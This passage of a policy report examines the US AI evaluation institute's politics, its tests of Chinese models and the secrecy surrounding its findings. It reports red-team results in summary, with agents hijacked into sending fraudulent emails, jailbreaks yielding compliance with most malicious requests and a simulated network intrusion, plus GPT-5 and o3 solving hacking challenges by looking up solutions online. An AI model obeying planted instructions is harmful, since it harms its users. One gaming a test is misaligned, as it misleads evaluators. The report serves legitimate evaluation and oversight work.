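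More ambitious proposals have made less progress. Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan included the institute in a much larger plan for regulating frontier AI, the discussion draft of U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Transformer reports that the draft would have authorized $100 million, moved the institute out of NIST but kept it in Commerce, and had it license private auditors. Most Democrats objected to the draft's limits on state AI laws. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower frontier AI bill in July, and by late November they were rewriting it to preserve stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

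Obernolte's bill to establish the institute has apparently not moved since June. AIP's tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists the committee vote as the bill's last action. The bill might be attached to the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress passes almost every year. The House approved its version of the defence bill by 216 to 212 on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Calvert-led priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing that version with a Senate committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

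In May, MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027* described AI provisions for the Pentagon's own systems, including a program for reporting AI incidents and faster approval of new models. None concerned the institute. In November, members of Congress were pressing for tighter controls on chip exports in the year-end bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). There is no firm evidence that anyone had added text on the institute, though negotiators still could.

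If Congress does not pass Obernolte's bill before the new session starts in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects them to ask how changes in leadership and staff have affected the institute's capacity and independence.

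## What the evaluations of Chinese models found and what they gained the institute

A small evaluator that needs powerful supporters has good reasons to test Chinese models. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the institute can download and test the models without asking permission. The results interest security agencies, which want to know what a rival's technology can do, and members of Congress. American companies have little reason to object, since their best models usually perform better.

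In April 2025 Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argued for such testing before a House subcommittee chaired by Jay Obernolte. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025), he said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised Washington that winter although its research was public, and that officials had at first relied on the company's own account of its models. He wanted a government team that could analyse foreign models before they made headlines. He suggested that NIST could house the team because it had technical credibility, flexible hiring and relatively high pay, but he conceded that national security was not its core mission. Three months later Trump's AI Action Plan directed the institute to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results.

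Evaluating Chinese models has a weakness as a way to win patrons, because the NSA, a university or a private testing firm can download the same weights. The institute's clearest advantage over other testers is its access to unreleased American models, which doesn't help with this work.

### DeepSeek in September 2025

The institute, then called CAISI, published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), this was the first time a government agency had comprehensively compared DeepSeek with leading American models.

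The testers compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Of the American models, only gpt-oss has open weights. The testers used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard scoring method. Some were public, and the institute had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. The testers ran DeepSeek's weights themselves instead of using the company's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

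The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in hacking and software engineering, where CAISI found that the American model solved over 20% more tasks. Another comparison, across 13 benchmarks, found that one American model, which Axios identified as GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 at a similar level of performance.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In a hijacking attack, an outsider's instructions divert an AI agent from the job its user gave it. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, followed such instructions 12 times as often as agents built on leading American models. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to answer requests it should refuse. When testers used one common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8%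 for the American models.

The 12-fold ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because 12 times a tiny risk may still be small. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, a secondary summary of the full report, gives one pair of rates. Hijackers got V3.1 to send fraudulent emails in 48% of attempts, but never got the leading American model to do so. The hijackings all took place in a simulated environment.

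According to the same summary, the institute measured censorship by asking the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Daily Security Review reports that the researchers called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested. They acknowledged that they had matched models imperfectly for the cost comparison. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) pointed out that the report was slightly out of date when it appeared, because DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in the same week.

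### Kimi K2 Thinking

The institute next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025. CAISI published the results on 12 December, alongside scores for the earlier models. The table leaves out the two versions of R1.

| Test (percentage score) | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
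| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
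| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

The institute concluded that Kimi was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It was behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 at hacking and software engineering, even though both were several months old. It had the highest score of any model on one maths contest, SMT 2025, but beat GPT-5 by less than one of the contest's 58 questions.

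The censorship results depended heavily on language. Kimi's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, much the same as R1-0528's. The figure was 7% in English and lower in Spanish and Arabic. The institute had enlarged its set of questions since September and warned against comparing the new scores with the old ones. It reported no results for Kimi on cost, hijacking or jailbreaks, so a buyer can learn much less about security from this study than from the DeepSeek one.

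Few people were using the model. A month after its release, it had only a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as R1 had at the same stage.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and compared V4 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It reported on capability and cost but gave no results for hijacking, jailbreaks or censorship.

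The institute's main conclusion was that DeepSeek V4 trailed the best American models by about eight months. It placed V4 near GPT-5, which was about eight months old, while DeepSeek's own figures showed it level with models about two months old.

The institute combined results from many tests using item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. The method assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, as it would for students and exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task is 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty and rises as ability exceeds difficulty. The institute found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It then put the abilities on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

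A single score for ability depends on how the testers weight the fields, and the institute weighted all five equally. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three maths contests, so the lag would have been shorter with more weight on maths. More weight on hacking would probably have made it longer, but the hacking score is one of the less reliable ones, because the testers ran V4 on only some of the challenges and estimated the rest.

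### The same model against three American ones

Readers can use the institute's figures to compare V4 with the American rival of their choice. In the table below, each rating gap is the difference between two of the institute's estimates, and each percentage is calculated from that gap with the institute's formula.

| American model | Rating compared with V4 | Its chance on a task that V4 solves half the time | Tests on which V4 scored higher |
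|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 460 points higher | 93% | 0 of 9 |
| Opus 4.6 | 199 points higher | 76% | 4 of 9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 51 points lower | 43% | 6 of 8 |

V4 is far behind GPT-5.5 and slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 mini, though the second gap is small enough that the margins of error could account for it. Someone could honestly cite the first row to say that American AI is well ahead, or the last row to say that DeepSeek has overtaken an American product.

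Which model costs less depends on how the buyer uses it. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, $0.0145 for input that the system had already stored, and $3.48 for output. OpenAI charged $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. Here are two hypothetical jobs at those prices, assuming that both models use the same number of tokens.

| Job | New input | Stored input | Output | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
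|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a long archive once | 1 million | none | 100,000 | $2.09 | $1.20 |
| Work as an agent that keeps rereading its notes | 100,000 | 5 million | 100,000 | $0.59 | $0.90 |

V4 costs 74% more for the first job and 34% less for the second. In practice, the models also use different numbers of tokens. If V4 used about 30% more output tokens than its rival to reach the same answer, its lower output price would save nothing.

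The institute avoided some of these problems by measuring the cost of running each model on whole tasks. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. But CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the figures exclude the cost of failed attempts.

The cost comparison also depended on the choice of American model. The testers ruled out models that were much weaker than V4 on public tests or much more expensive per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. They must have excluded GPT-5.5 for its price, since it was stronger than V4. This is a sensible way to compare similar products, but V4's cost was therefore compared with that of a different American model from the one that set the standard for capability.

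The September 2025 report also compared DeepSeek with different models on ability and price, which made DeepSeek look worse. V3.1 was less capable than GPT-5 and Opus 4 and more expensive than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Both findings can be true, and together they suggest that most buyers could find a suitable American model. But a reader who saw only the headlines might think that one American model was both much better and 35% cheaper.

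### What the Commerce Secretary made of it

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement took up a paragraph near the top of the September press release. He called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI "dominates". He also said the weakness of DeepSeek's models showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

The measurements support part of this. The American lead in hacking was large, and the hijacking and jailbreak results would worry anyone planning to build an agent on R1-0528. But "dominates" is a poor description of the results in science and maths. On MMLU-Pro, V3.1 scored 89.0% and the best American model 90.2%. V3.1 also beat Opus 4 on the science test and both maths contests in the table above, and it beat gpt-oss, the American open-weight model, on six of the eight tests. Benchmarks alone can't establish that relying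 on foreign AI is shortsighted, because that also depends on the alternatives, the user's needs and how the two governments behave.

Some press coverage overstated the findings further. Tom's Hardware wrote that American models generally outperformed DeepSeek "by 20 to 80%" and cost around 35% less. Daily Security Review gives the 20 to 80% range only for software engineering and hacking, and the 35% figure applied to one American model.

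Both Lutnick and the institute used political language. The institute said its duties included assessing "U.S. and adversary AI systems", and one of its headings stated that DeepSeek's models "advance" Communist Party narratives. The later pages on Kimi and V4 are plainer. They carry no statement from the Secretary and refer to models from the People's Republic of China (PRC) without using the word "adversary". The institute's testers could evidently describe a Chinese model neutrally when a politician was not using the results to make an announcement.

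### What critics objected to

Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the September report "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford develops models with their refusals removed, so he has a stake in how governments treat open models that readily comply with requests, but some of his objections are good.

Hartford complained that the institute had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, such as Meta's Llama or the French company Mistral's. Open models may generally have weaker safeguards than closed ones, in which case the security results would reflect DeepSeek's openness more than its Chinese origin. The institute did include one American open model, gpt-oss, which Hartford calls very easy to jailbreak, but one model is too few to separate the two explanations.

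Hartford also argued that the institute blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends a user's data to China, and running the weights on one's own computer, which need not send data anywhere. He is right that the report contains no evidence of hidden spying code in the weights. But his argument does not refute the hijacking results, because someone running an agent at home can also lose passwords if an outsider takes control of it.

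He pointed out that the testers checked both American and Chinese models for Chinese bias but checked neither for American bias. The results are therefore useful evidence that DeepSeek's models repeat the Chinese government's views more often, but they do not show which country's models are more truthful overall.

Hartford's criticism of the cost finding was weaker. He wrote that DeepSeek's models "allegedly cost more per token" and that the institute had provided no methodology. But the institute's claim was about the cost of reaching similar performance, and according to Daily Security Review, the full report explains how the testers chose the models to compare.

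His objection to private benchmarks is harder to settle, because the V4 results illustrate why testers want them. V4 roughly matched leading American models on benchmarks that DeepSeek had selected but did worse on several that DeepSeek had not reported. One of these was PortBench, which the institute had built and kept private, and on which V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. DeepSeek may have trained its model on material resembling the public tests, or it may have reported only the tests that suited it.

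The institute could also have picked tests that suited it, though it says it committed to the whole set before seeing the results. It used the settings that DeepSeek recommended and reproduced one of the company's own scores to check that the model was running properly. These are good safeguards against an unfair test, but the claim about choosing tests in advance would be more convincing if the institute had published its list beforehand, as medical researchers often do with clinical trials.

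Other researchers could check much of the September work. Tom's Hardware lists well-known public tests among the 19 tests, including AgentDojo, a framework for testing hijacking. NIST had already published the institute's improvements to AgentDojo, so other researchers could use them on any model.

### Independent tests

Outside tests of the same models agree with parts of the institute's findings. In January 2025, months before the institute's report, the news-rating company NewsGuard found that DeepSeek's chatbot gave a wrong answer or none to 83% of questions about the news, according to Meyer (2025), in *China’s DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation*. The chatbot corrected false claims only 17% of the time. Researchers had also warned that users could trick it into giving dangerous instructions. These findings fit the institute's results on jailbreaks and misleading answers, but NewsGuard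 tested the chatbot on news, while the institute tested the model weights on Chinese politics.

The Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek Says Xi Jinping Is a Dictator* (2025) reports a different result. Asked for a military assessment of China's chances in an invasion of Taiwan, R1 answered that an invasion seemed unlikely and that a Chinese victory was not guaranteed. A few conversations cannot refute an average over 190 questions, but they suggest that wording makes a large difference. The institute's finding that Kimi was much less censored in English than in Chinese is consistent with this.

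Two days after Kimi's release, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second in the world, just behind GPT-5, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025). The institute's scores are closer to that ranking than its phrase "modest improvement" suggests. A plain average of the eight scores in its table gives about 73% for both Kimi and Opus 4, and 81% for GPT-5. The firm and the institute also agreed that Kimi was the best open model of its time. They seem to disagree mainly about how near it came to GPT-5, and the institute's hacking tests probably account for some of that difference.

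Vals AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* ranks the model 26th of 34 on the company's main index, with a score of 51%. That ranking is poor evidence against either of the others, because a model's rank falls as companies release newer ones.

The closest thing to an outside check on the V4 estimate is DeepSeek's own report, which is not independent. In 2025, Fist had also estimated an eight-month lag for an earlier DeepSeek model by comparing it with an Anthropic model of similar ability. The figure is more believable as a rough description of the gap because two different methods produced it a year apart.

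### Would the institute publish good news about a Chinese model?

By May 2026, CAISI had already published some favorable findings about Chinese models. It called Kimi the best Chinese model and said Kimi had advanced the open-weight frontier. The findings on DeepSeek's new model, V4, were more awkward for the government, because CAISI reported as a key finding that V4 was more cost-efficient than other models of similar capability, seven months after a report had listed cost among DeepSeek's failings.

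CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026. Overall, it was as capable as an American model released six months earlier. The institute tried publicly available hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When the testers designed attacks specifically for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open models but not as long as closed American ones.

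The testers made some effort to be fair to GLM-5.2. On the maths tests they used a prompt recommended by its developer, Z.ai, and its scores would have been 5 to 10% lower without it. But in the safeguards tests, the American models had the extra filters that their companies provide to the public, while GLM-5.2 had none. This comparison is realistic for somebody choosing between a commercial service and a model to run at home, but it does not show which company trained its model better.

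The other report, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model. The two institutes found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the institutes called their results preliminary.

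Two of these reports are dated after June, when officials told the institute to stop publishing its assessments. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July, though it uses a share price from 17 July, and the Kimi K3 assessment is dated 23 July. Either the instruction did not cover Chinese models or somebody made exceptions. Any exemption may have ended by November, when the Associated Press found no current public reports.

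The institute has published results in which a Chinese model compared favourably with other Chinese or open models and, in one case, with a cheap American model. It has not had to decide whether to publish a result in which a Chinese model beat the best American ones overall. Lutnick had tied the September report so closely to American success that such a result would embarrass his department. The institute's testers might well want to publish it, but its recent directors have had little power to insist.

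CAISI's treatment of American models raises a separate question of fairness. Its list of publications up to June 2026 includes two tests of American models, both conducted jointly with the UK institute and dating from before CAISI's change of name in 2025. The later evaluations of named models on the list are of DeepSeek's. Most of CAISI's 40-odd evaluations are not on the list. The public therefore got a detailed account of the flaws in Chinese models but learned about American ones mostly when CAISI used them for comparison.

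An innocent explanation is that an American company might stop sharing unreleased models if the institute publicised their faults. The institute has also published at least one embarrassing finding about named American models, which it probably would not have done if it only wanted to make them look good. NIST reported that GPT-5 had solved hacking challenges in three instances by finding the solutions online, and that OpenAI's o3 had done so once. The testers caught no DeepSeek model doing this.

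### What the institute gained

The September report quickly drew attention in Washington. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, told Axios he hoped it would win more bipartisan support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies said the report confirmed long-standing warnings about Chinese models.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a security think tank, used the report to argue for tighter export controls. FDD's *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025) stressed that DeepSeek was nearly level in science and maths and had improved rapidly despite American restrictions on chips. Lutnick had presented the same numbers as proof that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". People with different aims could use the report, which is a good sign for the measurements and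 probably made the institute more useful to Congress.

But LaHood was seeking votes for a ban, and FDD asked the administration to lift a hiring freeze so that the Commerce Department could enforce export controls. Neither called for a larger budget for the institute, at least in those statements, and Congress did not provide one.

The work did bring the institute a steady supply of tasks. It went from one large report on DeepSeek to a series covering three Chinese companies, and it became faster. Its report on R1 came eight months after the model's release and its report on Kimi K3 came after one week, though the second study was much narrower. This is close to what Fist had asked for. The work also gave the American and British institutes a joint project, the study of Kimi K3.

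The tasks came more from the White House and the Commerce Department than from the security agencies. Trump's plan assigned the work before the first report appeared, so the reports did not win the institute that work, though they may have helped the institute keep it. The reports also gave Lutnick, who had saved the institute a few months earlier, a success to announce. Federal agencies provided patronage in the form of expertise by helping to build some of the private benchmarks, but the institute did not name the agencies in its announcement.

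Evaluating Chinese models may become more valuable to the institute because the NSA's voluntary testing programme does not cover open-weight models. The institute has experience testing them and does not have to compete with the new programme to do so. Its rivals are more likely to be the intelligence agencies, which already have orders to study threatening foreign AI. If those agencies build their own tests of Chinese models, they can keep every result secret, and the institute's main advantage will be that it can publish its results.

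## How security involvement affects what is published

A civilian evaluator can publish results that an intelligence agency would keep secret, but the US institute has published very little about American models. It is unclear whether security agencies are responsible. White House officials told the institute to stop publishing model assessments in June 2026, but it had largely stopped publishing about American models long before then. No reporter has named a security agency that asked for the halt.

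### What the institute published on American models

The US and UK institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October. They published the report four weeks later. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The report included a finding unfavorable to Anthropic. In most cases, publicly available jailbreaks got past the safeguards that the US institute tested.

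The full technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two institutes then called themselves, describes how the testers built their agents and calculated their margins of error. It also includes the instructions they gave to an automated grader. The US institute used 40 public hacking challenges and drew its biology questions from a public collection of nearly 2,000, so other researchers could repeat much of the work on the released model. The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe to release.

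A second joint report, on OpenAI's o1, appeared on 18 December 2024, 13 days after the model's release. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, specialists from the NSA and CISA helped the US institute with the hacking tests, and specialists from Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health helped with biology. The institute still published its scores and reported that o1 had solved three cryptography challenges that none of the comparison models could solve. Because the NSA's work includes breaking codes, this would have been an obvious finding to withhold if the agency had made secrecy a condition of its help. But publishing it revealed little, since the challenges were public and o1 was already on sale.

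That autumn the two institutes and their Singaporean counterpart also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks. NIST published an account of the tests, but the three bodies ran them to practise testing together and acknowledged that the benchmarks were probably too easy for current models.

In July 2025 the US institute looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its users. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's post, says the institute found two previously unknown flaws and built an attack that got past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day and told the public in September. The institute's own account is NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*.

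These publications cover a small part of the institute's work. In May 2026 NIST counted 40-odd evaluations, apparently tests under its agreements with developers, which would exclude the Chinese models. If so, full reports are public for at most 5% of them. Including ChatGPT Agent and the Llama exercise raises this to at most 10%. Both percentages are rough because NIST has not listed the evaluations and may have counted several tests of one model separately.

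The dates matter more than the exact share because the institute had already gone almost eighteen months without a full report on an American model when the White House intervened.

### The halt in June 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported the halt on 9 June, a week after Trump signed his order on testing, in an article that Hindustan Times carried. Unnamed sources told the Journal that the instruction from Cairncross and other officials applied while the administration implemented the order, and that the institute could keep testing models and working with other agencies. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, did not confirm or explain the instruction. She said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

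The reported reason implies that the halt was temporary. That reason should have mattered less after 1 August, when the White House said it had finished the voluntary testing framework that the order required, but the reports had not resumed by November.

The White House had NIST take down its May announcement, reportedly for the similar reason that Trump's order was not yet complete. Security is very unlikely to have been the reason, because the announcement described the agreements in general terms and gave no test results, and a press-release service had already copied it. Officials may not have wanted the Commerce Department to advertise arrangements that they were about to change.

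Analysts told the Journal that the institute had been able to share findings with the public and other researchers because it was a civilian agency. They thought the sharing was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control.

### Questions from Congress

Members of both parties objected. In a June letter, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the institute publish, arguing that open findings help other researchers and help American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. He also read the June order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share the new classified assessments with developers and researchers.

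On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on restricting access to advanced models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* quotes their request for "an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary". The senators warned that a "black-box" process could lead companies and governments to choose Chinese models over American ones.

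The most direct questions about the institute came on 13 August from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's select committee on China. Khanna (2026) asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the removal of the May announcement and the block on reports, and to reply by 1 September. He also complained that the institute no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to publish them "as appropriate". The June halt cannot fully explain this, because the institute's 1 May report on DeepSeek V4 had already left out censorship.

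The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But by early November, Cairncross's office had declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The White House also did not answer specific questions from the Associated Press about the institute that month.

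### What still appears

The institute still publishes guidance and methods, so the Associated Press's statement that it had "stopped publishing its research" is a little too broad. Together with the NSA and CISA, it wrote October's advice on runaway agents. On 24 November it released a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains by using a model. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February.

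Results for Chinese models also appeared in July, including the joint study of Kimi K3's hacking ability. The text of that study gives few details about American models. UK AISI and CAISI write that four publicly released closed models had completed the same simulated attack, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts, but do not name the four. The institute's May report on DeepSeek V4 had named the American models in its comparisons.

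On 28 October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark it had developed with the institute. It has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use for it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

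This is a useful public warning on a subject the government chose. But it came from a company that sells AI testing and hopes to build more benchmarks for the government. The scores also don't measure how much closer a novice would get to making a weapon, since a correct answer is only one part of that work. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that analysing the results and making policy should be left to the government, which has not published an analysis.

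### One finding, four ways to release it

Suppose the institute tests an unreleased American model on the simulated company network from the Kimi K3 study. The network has about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. Suppose also that the model succeeds in seven of ten attempts and, while attacking, finds an unknown flaw in remote-access software that thousands of real companies use.

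| Form of release | Who can check it | Who can act on it | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report, with methods and detailed results | Any researcher with access to the model and a similar network | The developer, software makers, network owners, customers and other governments | What the model can do and perhaps how, including the flaw if the authors describe it |
| Summary, with the score and main limits | Outside experts, partly, by running their own tests after release | The same people, with less to go on | That the model is worth stealing or misusing |
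| Notice to the developer alone | The developer | The developer, and anyone it chooses to tell | Nothing, unless the notice leaks |
| Classified memo | Officials and experts with clearance | Agencies that receive it, and the developer if they tell it | Nothing, unless a spy obtains it |

The full report gives readers the best chance of judging the result. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. A one-line statement that "the model completed the attack" would hide both the success rate and this uncertainty. A bank would also want to know that nobody was defending the simulated network. But describing the remote-access flaw before the vendor had fixed it would help attackers.

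A summary could omit the flaw but still report the score, the number of attempts and the lack of defenders. An attacker would learn that the model was good at hacking, which the developer's advertising might reveal anyway.

Notifying the developer privately is the quickest way to get the model fixed, as the ChatGPT Agent case shows, but it helps others less. The developer could add a filter to its model without telling the company that makes the remote-access software about the flaw. The institute should therefore notify that company too.

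The classified memo can include what intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers, which is a large advantage. But a hospital's network manager has no clearance, so she can't read the memo or act on it. If officials used the memo to restrict the model's sale, the developer might not be able to see the evidence against it.

The institute could combine these options by notifying the developer and the software maker on the first day, sending the memo in the same week, publishing a summary once the flaw was fixed and issuing the full report after the model's release. In 2024 it did something similar, telling the developers first and publishing afterwards. Sometimes the public version has to come sooner. The two institutes published their Kimi K3 results on 23 July, four days before its developer's deadline for releasing the weights, because nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded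 it.

### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

The best reason to withhold a finding is that it contains hazardous detail. The UK institute kept its biology findings out of both 2024 reports, while the US institute published its own. Both bodies were civilian, so a tester can be cautious without an intelligence agency's involvement. Both decisions may have been right. The American results came mostly from multiple-choice questions and would have been of little use to someone planning an attack, whereas an account of how a model corrected mistakes in a laboratory procedure might help such a person a lot. In the safeguards tests, the UK institute referred to one jailbreak only as "Known Attack #1", probably to avoid advertising it, but still reported the results.

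Testers also have good reason to keep their questions private, since they need to reuse them, but this is a poor reason to withhold scores. In 2024, the UK institute kept 32 of its 47 hacking challenges private and still published results.

Developers' trade secrets matter most before a release. Competitors would like to know how strong an unannounced model is, and companies don't want the public to hear of flaws they haven't yet fixed. These concerns weaken once the model is released and the flaws are fixed. OpenAI evidently thought so, since OpenAI itself publicised the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

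The o1 results are the clearest example of how secrecy could mislead officials. In the US institute's hacking tests, o1 solved 45% of the challenges and the best comparison model solved 35%. On the UK institute's "cybersecurity apprentice" challenges, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model solved 46%. Neither gap means much. By the method in the Claude report, a score of 45% on 40 challenges has a standard error of about eight percentage points. Readers can work this out because the institutes published both sets of results. An official who received only the American result in a secret memo might conclude that o1 was the most dangerous model available for hacking, and one who received only the British result might conclude that another model was more dangerous.

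The o1 testers also disclosed that they had to adapt their agents because the model had trouble using tools and formatting its output. NIST warned that a version better suited to tools might have scored higher. If a test is kept secret, outsiders cannot point out that a reassuringly low score might reflect formatting errors.

Secrecy also leaves buyers of American models without a warning. The institute has not published a full report on an American model since 2024, whereas anyone considering Kimi K3 can read that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attack code.

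Other governments also lose evidence. The British government is largely protected because its institute does its own tests, but a country without a testing institute has to rely on developers or on whatever other governments publish.

### Who wanted the secrecy?

There is little evidence that the security agencies silenced the institute. The NSA helped with a public report in 2024 and put its name on public guidance in 2026. The agency does care about secrecy, as its work with NIST on encryption showed, but its involvement in a test has not always kept the results from the public.

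The June order may change this. In 2024 the institute ran the tests and the NSA's specialists assisted. Under the order, the hacking benchmark is classified from the start, and the NSA has much more say over who sees the results. The institute could do most of the work and still be unable to publish any of it. For an evaluator that wants to stay open, who controls the test therefore matters more than whether a security agency takes part.

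Developers may be responsible for much of the gap in publication before June. They lend their models voluntarily, and the May announcement mentions information-sharing and product improvements but does not say who decides what is published. Transformer reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several flaws found by the UK institute and none found by the US institute. The American testers may have found nothing new, or may have reported their findings in a form that the companies could not repeat. The gap may also have more ordinary causes, since a full technical report takes time to write, the US institute has few staff, and Lutnick had told it to concentrate on other things.

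The White House is the best-documented source of the secrecy since June. Its officials reportedly ordered the halt and the removal of the announcement, and one of its offices refused to release documents on the framework. The exceptions to the halt included the hacking results for Kimi K3, which came out shortly before anyone could download and alter the model. If officials had mainly feared giving attackers ideas, they would have had at least as much reason to withhold those results as a study of an American model behind a company's filters, so they seem to have cared more about whose model it was. But there is also a reasonable security argument for the same choice, because a developer can quietly fix a closed model, while the only way to protect people from an open one is to warn them.

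Security concerns still played a part in the halt, but the institute could have received the same instruction even if it had refused all help from the NSA. A willing patron might have been useful, because officials would find it much harder to defend the halt on security grounds if the NSA's director told the White House that a summary of the latest hacking tests would reveal nothing sensitive.

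## Which risks a security mandate covers and which it leaves out

Security agencies want to know whether an AI model can break into computers or help someone make a weapon. They have much less reason to ask whether it rejects job applicants with foreign names, harms lonely teenagers who talk to it every night, or puts bookkeepers out of work. Critics of patronage expect an evaluator that depends on security work to stop asking about these things too. The US government's testing plans narrowed between 2024 and 2026, but the security agencies seem to have caused less of this than the critics might suppose.

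### The official scope in 2024, 2025 and 2026

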